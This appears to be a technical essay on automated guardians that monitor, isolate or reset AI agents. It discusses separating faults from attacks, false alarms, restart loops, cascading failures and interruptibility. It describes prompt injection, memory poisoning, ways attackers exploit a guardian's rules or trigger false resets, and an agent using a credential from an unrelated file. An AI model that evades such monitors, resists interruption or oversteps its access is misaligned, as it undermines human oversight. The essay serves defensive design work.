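On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent customers a routine update to its virus definitions, the descriptions its software uses to recognise viruses. The update misidentified svchost.exe, a file that Windows uses to run many background services, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the file. Many of these computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Hospitals and universities in the United States were among the organisations affected. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the repair, so technicians often had to fix machines one at a time. McAfee later acknowledged that its tests had not covered the affected combination of Windows and its own software.

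The quarantined file was working correctly, so this was a false alarm. It shows two ways the isolation rule can mislead. First, *L_f* varies greatly between components. Quarantining a random document does little harm, but if losing svchost.exe does 100 units of harm and missing a virus does 20, the guardian should be more than 83% sure before it acts. Second, the rule treats each alarm separately. All the affected computers received the same faulty definition, so they failed together, which can't be predicted from an average false-alarm rate. A guardian that supervises many copies of an agent could limit how many it isolates per hour without a person's approval.

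### Evidence from industrial control systems

Ahmed and colleagues compared data from two pressure sensors in a test water distribution system. One sensor recorded a leak caused by an attacker and the other recorded a similar fault, and a statistical detector could not distinguish the two.

A guardian might distinguish a fault from an attack in several ways. Faults tend to be sudden and random, while attackers plan ahead and may stay for a long time. The guardian can also check cause and effect. If a valve fails, the flow sensor behind it shows a change, but a failed flow sensor does not affect the valve. An attacker who falsifies the flow reading may therefore have to interfere with the valve as well, and a simultaneous change in both would be suspicious. Designers could also add a virtual sensor, which has no physical parts that can break, so any interference with it must come from an attacker.

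Ahmed and colleagues proposed these ideas in an opinion paper and did not test them. The nearest equivalent of a virtual sensor for an AI agent is a decoy password that no legitimate task requires. But the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file when no attacker was present, so even the use of a decoy would not prove an attack.

#### A test based on direction

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, propose a mathematical test for machines whose faults and attacks have different physical effects. In their example, two numbers describe the machine's state. A fault pushes these numbers in the direction (2, 5), and an attacker who controls the machine's commands can push them only in the direction (3, 2). A program estimates the disturbance and calculates

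*M* = distance from the attack line − distance from the fault line.

If *M* is positive, the disturbance is closer to the fault line and the program reports a fault. If *M* is negative, it reports an attack. If *M* is zero, it cannot tell. With their directions and some invented disturbances, the results are:

| True cause | Disturbance | Distance from attack line | Distance from fault line | *M* | Verdict |
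|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 | Fault |
| Attack | (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | Attack |
| Both at once | (5, 7) | 3.05 | 2.04 | 1.01 | Fault |

The last row breaks the method's assumption that faults and attacks never happen together. The method also assumes that the attacker has not falsified the sensor readings.

Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack, and the test identified both. In the fault case, *M* was not positive for the first 0.2 seconds, because the program needed that time to estimate the disturbance. A guardian that acted immediately could have treated the fault as an attack. Roy and Dey also discuss attacks designed to mimic faults. The simulation leaves out the hardest case, an attack that copies a fault exactly, because the two lines for the simulated machine meet only at zero.

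Text usually has no such separate directions. A false sentence in an agent's memory may be identical whether a faulty tool or a hostile web page led the agent to write it.

#### Comparing records

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, use more kinds of evidence. They study software that manages equipment such as solar panels and batteries. Their method compares three records of each measurement: the reading at the device, the message on the network and the entry in the software's log. It also checks whether the value is unusual and traces it through later calculations. They tried it on five cases:

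| Case | What the records show | True cause | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three records agree on an unusual value | Fault | Fault |
| 2 | The message and log agree with each other but not with the device | False data from an attacker | False data from an attacker |
| 3 | The device's reading is normal, but a value later in the program is not | Attack on the program's memory | Attack on the program's memory |
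| 4 | All three records agree on a somewhat unusual value, and the program's calculations then go wrong | Attack on the program's memory | Attack on the program's memory |
| 5 | The device's reading is unusual, and the message and log give a value about 4% lower | Fault | False data from an attacker |

In the fifth case, a real fault caused the failure, but an attacker altered the network message to mislead the analysis. The analyst correctly detected tampering but gave the wrong reason for the failure. A guardian that followed this diagnosis might search for an intruder while the faulty equipment kept running. Allowing more than one answer would be safer. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, reports a primary cause, any secondary causes and a level of confidence. Its list of causes includes tool failures, hallucinations and active attacks.

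The five cases show how the method works, but not how often it is right. Ahsan and colleagues constructed the events themselves, and a human analyst chose which paths to examine and made the final judgement.

A harness could make similar comparisons. Suppose the online shop's agent writes that the refund limit is $1,000. If the shop's database returned $100 but the harness received $1,000, something changed the value on the way. If both records show $100, the error arose in the agent. However, a hostile web page often reaches the agent exactly as its owner published it. The records then agree, as they do after an ordinary fault, even though the page is an attack.

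### Self, non-self and danger

The immune system has to decide which cells to attack, and computer scientists have borrowed two theories of how it does so. In 1994 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed a method based on self/non-self discrimination, the idea that the body attacks whatever does not belong to it. Their method, negative selection, has four steps:

1. Describe the protected files or normal behaviour as short strings, called self.
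2. Generate random strings to serve as detectors.
3. Delete every detector that matches self, much as the thymus removes immune cells that would attack the body.
4. Compare the remaining detectors with the system as it runs, and raise an alarm if one of them matches.

Two strings match if they agree in a set number of consecutive positions. If that number is three, the detector 0010 matches the self string 0011, so the third step deletes that detector. The detector 1000 does not match 0011, so it remains. If a file later changes from 0011 to 1001, detector 1000 matches the new string and raises an alarm.

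The method works without examples of attacks but needs a complete description of self. The McAfee definition was in effect a detector that matched a healthy Windows file, and testing it against the right set of files would have removed it. An agent that learns is harder to protect, because each new note it writes counts as non-self at first.

Also in 1994, the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed danger theory, which holds that the immune system responds mainly to signals from damaged cells. This would help explain why the body tolerates food and harmless gut bacteria. Computer scientists later suggested that intrusion detectors should look for signs of damage too. For an agent, these might include failed tests, deleted records or a rise in customer complaints.

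| What happens | Unfamiliar behaviour | Visible damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts using a new, approved tool | Yes | No |
| The agent deletes live data by mistake with a familiar command | No | Yes |
| An intruder copies the customer list with a new command | Yes | No |
| An intruder deletes live data with a familiar command | No | Yes |

A guardian that looks for damage would leave the new tool alone, but it would also miss the theft of the customer list. Even using both signals together does not separate the mistaken deletion from the malicious one, because the two deletions have the same entries in the table.

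*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) develops the comparison further for AI agents. It proposes six layers of defence, from secure hardware to groups of agents that share protective measures called vaccines. A vaccine can be a rule or a small change to the model. Before adopting a vaccine, the system tests it on examples of harmless behaviour. The share of examples it wrongly blocks is its autoimmunity rate, and the system rejects any vaccine whose rate exceeds a limit, typically between 1% and 5%.

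Those limits look high given how rare attacks are. In the example of 10,000 sessions, a vaccine that wrongly blocked 1% to 5% of normal sessions would interrupt 95 to 475 of them, compared with 10 attacks. If the rate applied to individual actions, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong block even at 1%, assuming independent errors.

Sharing vaccines could also repeat McAfee's mistake. An agent checks that a vaccine comes from a genuine source before loading it, but McAfee's faulty update came from a genuine source too. Vaccines in this design expire and are audited after release, but Shen and colleagues say they have not yet run large-scale experiments to measure the autoimmunity rate, and that methods for setting a limit on that rate are underdeveloped.

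### Tests on language-model agents

Few studies have directly tested whether a guardian can tell benign failures from attacks on language-model agents. The closest is *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), which monitored groups of agents doing tasks such as planning trips and analysing home inspection reports.

Their system first learns the patterns of normal runs, including how long agents take, how much text they process and what they write. It raises an alarm when a run does not fit these patterns. A language model then reads the record and labels the run as normal or as one of five problems: bias, hallucination (a claim the model made up), direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection or memory poisoning. The last three are attacks, through the user's input, an outside source such as a web page, and the agent's stored information. These are the results of the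 first stage, before the language model assigns a label, for agents based on GPT-4o mini:

| Problem | Kind | Runs classified correctly | Normal runs that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Benign failure | 76.5% | 11.6% |
| Bias | Benign failure | 66.4% | 32.6% |
| Direct prompt injection | Attack | 80.2% | 23.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Attack | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| Memory poisoning | Attack | 47.7% | 65.4% |

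Half of the test runs contained a problem, so guessing would have classified about 50% correctly. The high score for indirect injection is probably partly due to the attack that Solomon and colleagues chose, which lured the agent into following one deceptive link after another and made the run unusually long. Memory poisoning mainly changed the text, and a text-only version of the detector classified 71.5% of those runs correctly.

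The labelling stage was useful for recognising normal runs and reduced false alarms by about 60% on average. It also labelled 78% of the biased runs correctly, but it tended to label attacks as hallucinations. Solomon and colleagues suggest that this is because an attack, like a hallucination, can pull an agent's answer away from its task. Given the losses in the earlier example, this is the worse mistake, because the guardian would retry the task with the intruder still present.

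The detector would also raise far too many alarms if attacks were rare. Across all the tests, it caught 76.8% of problems and raised alarms on 26.7% of normal runs. At those rates, the invented mix of 10,000 sessions would produce about eight alarms from attacks, 384 from benign failures and 2,534 from normal sessions. Even if the labelling stage removed 60% of the alarms from normal sessions and none of the others, only about 0.5% of the remaining alarms would come from attacks. That is far below the 4.8% threshold, so an alarm would not justify isolation.

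The detector made even more mistakes after a legitimate change to the agents. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip-planning agents a tool for checking the weather, the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. Retraining the detector takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor, but the original training data came from more than 2,000 simulated normal runs per application. A team that changes its tools every week might struggle to collect enough new runs before the next change.

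The models in these tests, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, are much weaker than current ones, and a stronger model might label the runs better. But there is other evidence that diagnosis is difficult. The review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that even frontier models did poorly at identifying the failing step on the Who&When benchmark.

The questions in a guardian's instructions can also bias its diagnosis. *PropGuard* asks a language model whether an agent is an attacker or the victim of one. It advises the model to compare the agents' memories and treat those with extra passages as probably poisoned. That may work in a test where all the agents start with the same request, but in the online shop, the agent that handles kettles should have notes that the others lack.

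### Better diagnosis through provenance

The same behaviour can have different causes, so a guardian may do better to look for the text that led to it. *AttriGuard* (2026) does this for tool calls. It reduces the influence of outside text on the agent and checks whether the agent still proposes the same call, rather than relying on the agent's own explanation. A refund call should remain if the user asked for the refund, but will probably disappear or change if a hidden instruction on a web page caused it.

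*AttnTrace* (2025) traces a completed action back to the text that caused it. In a test with malicious entries in an agent's memory, the attack mostly stopped working after the experimenters removed the passages that *AttnTrace* identified.

Both methods show whether outside text caused an action, but not whether anyone meant harm. Suppose a supplier's out-of-date manual tells the agent to run a command that deletes the wrong folder. The agent drops the command when the manual's influence is reduced, just as it would drop an injected command. A correct action can also depend on outside text, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email. To determine intent, the guardian needs further evidence, such as who wrote the text, whether that person had permission, and whether the text was hidden from human readers.

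A diagnostic test also has to be quite accurate before it should change the guardian's decision. Suppose a provenance check is positive for 80% of the attacks that triggered an alarm, 10% of the benign failures and 5% of the normal sessions. A positive result raises the probability of an attack from 24% to 75%. A negative result lowers it only to 6.6%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold for isolation, so the guardian should isolate the agent whichever result it gets. For a negative result to make isolation unnecessary, the check would have to catch at least 86% of attacks, with the same error rates on benign failures and normal sessions.

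### A first response that suits either cause

A guardian can also postpone the diagnosis by starting with steps that are useful after both a fault and an attack:

1. Hold back actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and emails, but let the agent continue reading and drafting.
2. Copy the conversation, memory, files and tool records to storage that the agent cannot change.
3. Replace the agent's access keys with new ones that expire soon.
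4. Pass urgent work to a replacement that starts from an older checkpoint.
5. Look for the cause in the saved copy, and then repair or isolate the original agent.

The order matters because a restart can erase evidence that exists only in the running agent. Replacing the keys may also interrupt other programs that share the old ones, and the older checkpoint may contain the same problem.

Suppose this response costs 0.1 units per alarm and reduces the loss from an attack from 20 units to 2. For the 39 alarms in the example, the losses would be:

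| Response to every alarm | Loss from the response | Loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, as if it were a fault | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Isolate, as if it were an attack | 29.5 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Contain first, then diagnose | 3.9 | 19 | 22.9 |

The totals in the table include nothing for retries and assume that isolation prevents all the harm. Containment has the lowest total, but only because it prevents 90% of the damage from an attack. If it prevented less than about 87%, isolating the agent after every alarm would be better. Containment may reach that level for an agent that handles payments, because the harness can hold a payment back, but not for an agent that has already sent out a customer list.

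In other designs too, the first response doesn't depend on the cause. Proactive recovery restarts machines on a schedule, without diagnosis. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares an agent's internal activations with a normal pattern and corrects them when they differ too much, so the agent can stay in the group. The correction might fix some model errors as well as attacks, but like activation capping, it leaves any hostile text in place. SafeHarness relies more on diagnosis, because it rolls back only when a second model detects an injected instruction.

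An attacker who knows the guardian's rules can exploit them. If the guardian retries after a fault but isolates the agent after an attack, the attacker benefits from making an attack look like a fault. The attacker can also put an obvious but harmless instruction on a popular web page, so that a guardian isolates every agent that reads it. A mild first response makes this second tactic less effective. With the losses above, 20 such false alarms would do as much damage as one missed attack if the guardian isolated the agent each time, compared with 200 if it only contained the agent.

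## How do guardians themselves cause failures?

When a guardian isolates a healthy agent by mistake, the damage is often limited to that agent for a few hours. Resets do much more harm when they lead to further resets, because the cycle can continue long after the original fault is gone.

### Restart loops

A restart loop occurs when the cause of a failure survives the reset. Suppose the online shop's agent answers tickets in order and removes each one from the queue only after answering it. If a ticket has an attachment that crashes the agent, that ticket is still first in the queue when the guardian restarts the agent, so the agent opens it and crashes again. No other customer gets an answer until somebody removes that ticket.

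*Why Your On-Call AI Agent Needs a Guardian* (Doshi, 2026) describes a similar loop in agents that repair software outages. The agent acts when the error rate rises, and acts again when it rises again, until it has tried everything in its instructions and left the system in a state that nobody planned. It may have restarted a healthy service that others depend on. Doshi's prototype guardian counts the attempts at each action during an incident. After a set number of attempts without improvement, it blocks the action and calls a person. Doshi found that number hard to choose and would want data from real incidents to set it.

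Such a limit is a reset budget, like the restart limits of Erlang's supervisors. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) adapts those limits to language-model agents and also changes the conditions of each restart. The agent resumes from its last accepted checkpoint with outside evidence of what went wrong and a narrower task. For example, the shop's agent could restart with an instruction to skip the ticket.

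A budget has to cover every kind of recovery, because an agent limited to three retries could otherwise make new plans forever. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) keeps separate counters for retries, new plans, substitute tools, switches to another model, time and money, and includes failed attempts in the counts.

With a fixed limit on restarts, an agent may stay down after the problem has ended. *Wactorz* (2026), a system of agents that write their own code, therefore sets no limit on restarts after a crash. Instead it uses backoff, waiting longer before each restart, up to an hour. If the delay starts at one second and doubles each time, an agent that crashes immediately restarts 34 times in the first day, compared with 86,400 times at a fixed one-second delay. But if the outage ends just after a failed restart, the agent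 stays down for another hour. Backoff also can't fix a permanent fault, so *Wactorz* does not restart agents whose code fails to compile and reports them to the user instead.

### Cascades

Suppose ten agents share the shop's tickets and each is working at 80% of its capacity. If the guardian resets three of them, the other seven have to do the work of ten, which puts them at 114%. In general, if the guardian resets *k* of *n* agents that were each working at a fraction *u* of capacity, the rest work at

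*nu* / (*n* − *k*).

The load on the remaining agents stays at or below 100% of capacity only if the fraction being reset, *k*/*n*, is at most 1 − *u*, where *u* is the normal load as a fraction of capacity. The shop can therefore lose no more than two agents at once. Overloaded agents reply slowly, so a guardian with a timeout may reset them too. If it resets one of the seven still running, the other six are at 133%.

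Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, analysed a case like this at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager was supposed to keep enough servers active:

1. Some servers crashed, and the others became overloaded.
2. The overloaded servers were too busy to send their heartbeat signals.
3. The manager put the silent servers to sleep and woke idle ones to replace them. Sleep took effect quickly, but waking a server took longer.
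4. In the meantime, the remaining servers had even more work. They missed heartbeats too, so the manager put them to sleep.
5. The replacements woke up, became overloaded and missed their own heartbeats.

The number of active servers kept rising and falling after the crashed ones had recovered, even though the manager and the servers were all following their rules.

To fix this, Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose removing a silent server only after its replacement has had time to start. The delay must exceed the start-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. If a replacement agent needs five minutes to start and the timeout is 30 seconds, the guardian should wait more than five and a half minutes. They proved that this works in a simplified model where overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The delay is a problem if an intruder controls the silent agent. The guardian could immediately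 withdraw the agent's access to payments but let it answer simple questions until the replacement is ready.

Planned resets can avoid the gap. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Anthropic kept the old and new versions of its Research system running side by side during updates and moved work across gradually, so agents could finish what they had started. This requires enough spare capacity to run both versions.

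### Metastable failure

Some systems stay overloaded after the extra load has gone, even if no further component fails. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a burst of requests, briefly overloads the system. The system responds with extra work, such as retrying failed requests, and that work keeps it overloaded.

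For example, a database might handle up to 300 requests per second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the two together can handle 3,000. Restarting the cache empties it, and the database then gets ten times as many requests as it can handle. If the database answers too late to be useful, the cache may never refill. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) uses these numbers to explain why operators accept the risk, since avoiding it would mean serving far fewer customers on the same equipment.

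Huang and colleagues examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers ended more than half by reducing the load, for instance by rejecting requests. They sometimes restarted servers to clear their queues.

#### Retries

A guardian that kills a slow agent and starts its task again is repeating a request. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested what such repetition does to vLLM, software that runs language models. Requests arrived at 60% of capacity, except for 107 seconds at 270%. Each client gave up after two minutes. With one of the models, these were the results after the burst:

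- Without retries, normal service returned in eight to nine minutes.
- With up to three retries per request, none of the requests that arrived over the next 12 minutes succeeded. Four attempts at each request come to 240% of capacity.
- When the server also cancelled work that clients had abandoned, some requests succeeded, but normal service did not return in any run.

Cancellation failed because the server had often done much of the work on a request before cancelling it. In closely traced runs, 79% to 85% of the server's work on prompts went to requests that it later cancelled.

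Zhang and Wang restored service by limiting retries to 10% of first attempts, though many requests from the burst never got an answer. Another method connected each retry to the original request if that was still running, and it delivered every answer, though some were late. A guardian could do the same by letting a restarted agent collect the answer its predecessor was waiting for, but the server then has to keep abandoned work running for a while. When the server cancelled abandoned work immediately, retries had nothing to reconnect to and service did not recover.

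Retries can also arrive all at once. In *FailureAtlas* (2026), a simulation has 100 agents switch simultaneously to a model provider that accepts 15 requests per minute. If they all retry every second, they keep hitting the limit. Even perfectly spaced, their requests would take nearly seven minutes. *FailureAtlas* recommends backoff with jitter, a random variation in each wait, and a shared circuit breaker that temporarily stops all calls. The breaker also blocks calls that would have succeeded.

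#### Agents that lose their cache

*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports a metastable failure specific to agents. An agent sends its whole conversation to the model at every step, so the server stores its earlier calculations to avoid repeating them. In the paper's tests, processing the prompt for a typical step took about 0.15 seconds with the stored calculations and about two seconds without them. When the server slows down, more agents are in progress at once and their stored calculations no longer fit in memory. The server discards some, has to recalculate them, and slows down further.

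In 12 pairs of tests, both runs in a pair received the same agent sessions at the same times, at about 70% of capacity, but one run also received extra sessions for five minutes. In nine pairs, only the run with the extra sessions became permanently slow, with about half the normal throughput and a backlog that was still growing 70 minutes later. The run without the extra sessions was never the only one in its pair to fail.

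A reset can itself trigger a failure. Huang and Liu emptied the store and interrupted the running requests, as a server restart would, without adding load. One of five servers never recovered. A guardian that restarts model servers when they seem slow can therefore turn a brief delay into a lasting one.

Admitting fewer new sessions rescued only one of seven matched runs that had collapsed. Pausing agents that had already started rescued all seven within six minutes. The agents finished their current step before pausing, so they kept their work. A guardian could pause agents instead of resetting them, but users would wait longer.

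### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a disruption of about fourteen and a half hours in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 (Pacific time). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several automatic systems that made it worse.

The outage began with the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. DNS records tell computers which network address belongs to a name. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for these records, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them:

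1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner wrote newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was no longer valid.
4. The second Enactor began deleting outdated plans, including the one that was now in force. This removed every address from the record.
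5. The deletion left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could update, so people had to repair them by hand.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 PM, and engineers had restored its DNS records by 2:25 AM. A guardian that restores an agent's files could make the same mistake of replacing a newer version with an older one if it checks the version of its baseline and writes the files some time later. A safer design would have the storage system compare versions at the moment of writing and reject an older one. An owner who wants the old version would have to save it again under a new number.

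Recovery from the outage caused the next problem. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs a current lease, a kind of temporary registration, before it can start new virtual machines on a server. Many leases had expired during the outage, and when the manager tried to renew them all, each renewal took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 AM, engineers limited new work and restarted some of the manager's machines. The restarts worked because they emptied the queues of the accumulated work that was causing the problem, and by 5:28 AM the leases were back.

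Health checks then removed capacity that was working. New virtual machines went into service before their network settings had reached them, so checks failed even on healthy equipment. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, kept removing equipment and returning it when the next check passed. This overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which caused AWS's automation to withdraw capacity from whole groups of data centres. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic withdrawals, which brought the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors. The engineers switched automatic withdrawals back on at 2:09 PM.

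Automation in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, responded to expired credentials by replacing the machines concerned, but no replacements could start. The affected databases were unavailable while they waited for new machines, some until 4:05 AM on 21 October, long after the original fault.

### When most health checks fail at once

AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed checks. A similar rule for the shop might allow only two resets at a time. This would delay recovery when many agents really are faulty. If five agents are compromised and each reset takes ten minutes, the last one stays in service for 20 minutes before its reset begins.

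A guardian can also ignore its health checks when most of them fail together. Envoy, a program that routes network traffic, does this by default when fewer than half of its servers are healthy. If each of ten agents independently has a 1% chance of failing a check, the chance that seven or more fail at once is about one in a trillion, so a fault in the checker or the network is a much more likely cause.

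But a bad update can also make every agent fail at once, as McAfee's did to computers, and ignoring the checks would then leave all the broken agents running. The rule also lets an intruder disable the guardian by compromising more than half of the agents. It therefore works better for slow replies and missed heartbeats than for signs of tampering, which call for a person to step in and a temporary hold on dangerous actions.

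### Shared causes

If a guardian depends on something the agent also depends on, one fault can disable both. AWS (2021) explained after an outage that its monitoring ran on the same internal network as the services that assign network names, check permissions and partly control its virtual machines. When that network became congested, engineers also lost monitoring data they needed to find the cause.

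A guardian that uses the same model as the agent creates a less visible version of this problem. Suppose an agent dangerously misreads 2% of its tasks and a guardian misses 5% of those errors. One task in 1,000 then goes wrong unnoticed. If the two use the same model and the guardian shares the agent's misreading half the time, at least one task in 100 goes wrong unnoticed, even though each performs as well as before on its own.

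The usual remedy is to build the guardian independently, with a different model, separate data and its own network connection. This costs more to run, the second model may be worse at the job, and the two systems are less independent than they seem. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which people separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. A simple rule that blocks refunds above $100 may be less capable than a second model, but it can't misread the ticket because it checks only the amount.

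Designers also need to decide what a guardian does when its data sources fail. AWS's support website could bypass the system that checks customers' accounts if that system didn't respond. During the 2025 outage, the system responded with wrong data, and the website shut out legitimate customers. Blocking every action when data are missing can stop a whole business, but allowing every action offers no protection. A compromise would be to allow only reversible actions until the data are available again.

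### Provoked resets

An attacker can disable an agent by deliberately triggering its guardian. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have long had this weakness, since anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out. If a strange email makes a shop's guardian take the agent offline for a ten-minute reset, an attacker can keep the agent out of service by sending one every ten minutes.

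Safety filters for language models produce many false positives, which attackers can exploit. Paul Röttger and colleagues reported in 2023 that some models refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In 2024 Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao showed that an attacker could make Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests for danger, reject more than 97% of users' requests by adding short, harmless-looking pieces of text to them. The attacker must first get the text into those requests, for instance by altering a template that users share. Agents may make this easier, because they read emails and web pages that strangers wrote.

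*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources. It reserves a fixed share of the agent's total text allowance for recovery, and all recovery attempts share that reserve, one counter and one deadline. Renaming an agent does not reset the counter, and a successful recovery does not renew the allowance. These rules limit how much of the agent's resources an attack can waste.

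The attacker can still use up the recovery budget. If it allows five recoveries, five hostile emails leave none for the next genuine failure. The shop could set a smaller limit for each customer so that one sender can't use up everyone's share, though an attacker with many accounts could get around it. The guardian could also set the suspicious email aside and let the agent continue with other tickets. This delays only the sender's request, but the sender may be an honest customer whose email looks strange.

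Requiring more evidence makes resets harder to provoke. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) presents a system that investigates possible intrusions into computer networks. It opens an investigation when a machine makes more than 25 logins in ten seconds, which an attacker could easily fake. But it can't reach a verdict without evidence from at least two sources, and a person has to approve any action.

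The quality of a human approval decision depends on how much time the person has to make it. Vallabhaneni and colleagues cite security centres that receive 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false. Reviewing 10,000 alerts at two minutes each would take about 42 people working eight hours a day. In tests of SENTINEL-RL, the median time from detection to approval was 6.3 seconds, which would leave hardly any time to read the evidence. A guardian should therefore send people only a few cases, such as exhausted reset budgets and irreversible actions.

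### Lost evidence

A quick reset can delete evidence that someone would need to prevent the next one, such as the conversation and any temporary files. It can also hide a recurring bug, as the watchdog's resets did in the product that crashed thousands of times per second. If a bug corrupts the shop agent's notes every night and the guardian restores them in six seconds, nobody may notice until the shop runs 500 agents and the same bug causes 500 resets a night.

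Ordinary measurements may not reveal the problem either. Zhang and Wang found that vLLM counts a prompt only after the model has begun to answer it. In their traced runs with retries and cancellation, the counter missed between a third and half of the work on prompts. An operator who relied on it would have underestimated how much work was wasted on cancelled requests.

A guardian should save a snapshot before each reset and count resets by cause. *RegenHarness* (2026), which controls robots, records the failure, the evidence, the earlier attempts and the remaining budget before it plans another attempt, so it can forbid repeating the same action without new evidence. A record of the agent's steps is useful even when nothing crashes. When users complained that Anthropic's Research system missed easy-to-find information, the developers could not tell whether the searches, the choice of sources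 or the tools caused the problem until they added detailed records.

Saving a snapshot of a failed agent before resetting it takes time and storage. Copying 4 GB at 200 MB per second takes 20 seconds, so a six-second reset becomes a 26-second one. If 100 agents fail together, the 400 GB of copies may overload the network when the other agents need it. A guardian could save a full snapshot for the first failure of each kind and a short record for repeats, but it might misclassify a new failure as a repeat and save too little. Snapshots may also contain customers' data and working passwords, so they need protection and a deletion date.

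### Testing a guardian before it has power to act

During a trial period, a guardian can monitor real agents and record the actions it would take without taking them. SENTINEL-RL lets its developers run an experimental version this way alongside the active one. Such a trial can reveal false resets that can't be seen later, because once a guardian has reset an agent, nobody can tell whether the agent would have recovered by itself.

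The new guardian doesn't carry out resets during the trial, so it can't protect the agents. A short trial also gives little evidence of how often the guardian makes mistakes. If ten agents run for 30 days without a mistaken reset order, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 100 agent-days, at 95% confidence. Nor can the trial reveal cascades or restart loops, because these begin only after a real reset.

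Fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures in a test environment, can reveal them. To test whether a guardian responds suitably to different causes, developers can pair each benign failure with an attack that looks similar:

| Benign failure | Similar attack | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's outdated page gives a wrong refund rule | An intruder adds the same rule to the page | The page's editing history |
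| A bug cuts off half of the agent's notes | An intruder deletes the same half | The record of which account changed the file |
| A busy server delays every agent | An attacker floods the server with requests | The senders of the requests |
| A tool returns a garbled reply | An attacker sends the same garbled reply | None, if the attacker controls the tool |

The comparison can follow Huang and Liu's paired runs. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and receive the same tickets at the same times, so that they differ mainly in the cause of the failure. A third run with no failure shows how often the guardian intervenes unnecessarily. The developers then record what the guardian did, how much good work it discarded, whether the harm stopped and whether other agents were harmed.

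When evidence distinguishes the two cases in a pair, the test should check whether the guardian uses it. When no such evidence exists, the test should measure how much harm the guardian's response does in each case. Removing pairs without such evidence would make the guardian appear better at diagnosis than it is.

A simple calculation shows how likely a difference is to arise by chance. In Huang and Liu's experiment, exactly one run failed in nine of the pairs, and it was always the run with the burst. If the burst had made no difference, either run in each of these pairs would have been equally likely to be the one that failed, and the chance of all nine agreeing would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%. Suppose a guardian isolates only one of the two agents in 15 of 40 pairs, and in 12 of those it isolates the attacked one. If the guardian were guessing, the chance of a result at least that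 uneven would be about 3.5%. But it still responds the same way to both causes in the other 25 pairs.

The tests should run with many agents at a realistic load and continue long after the fault has ended. Ten idle agents can lose three without trouble, and a test that stops after five minutes can't distinguish a slow recovery from a permanent failure. Each fault also needs many repetitions. Some of Huang and Liu's servers collapsed after 11 or 13 extra sessions, while another kept working after 17. If a reset causes a collapse one time in five, as emptying the store did in their small sample, three tests will all miss it about half the time.

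## How do resets affect an agent that learns?

Each time a guardian interrupts an agent that learns, it changes the agent's experience, and so may change its later behaviour. A guardian that stops an agent whenever it uses a certain tool may train the agent to avoid the tool or the guardian. Even a long test of the guardian can miss this effect, because it appears only when the agent learns from the interrupted runs.

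Most research on this question concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more. The standard account, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), examines how people could interrupt such an agent repeatedly without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, somebody shuts the robot down and carries it in. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

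### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the agent's own behaviour. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function *I* gives the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has pressed a button.
- The interruption policy determines what the agent does in the meantime, such as standing still.
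- The sequence *θ*ₜ limits how reliably the agent obeys. The probability of an interruption at time *t* is *θ*ₜ × *I*, and *θ*ₜ rises towards 1.

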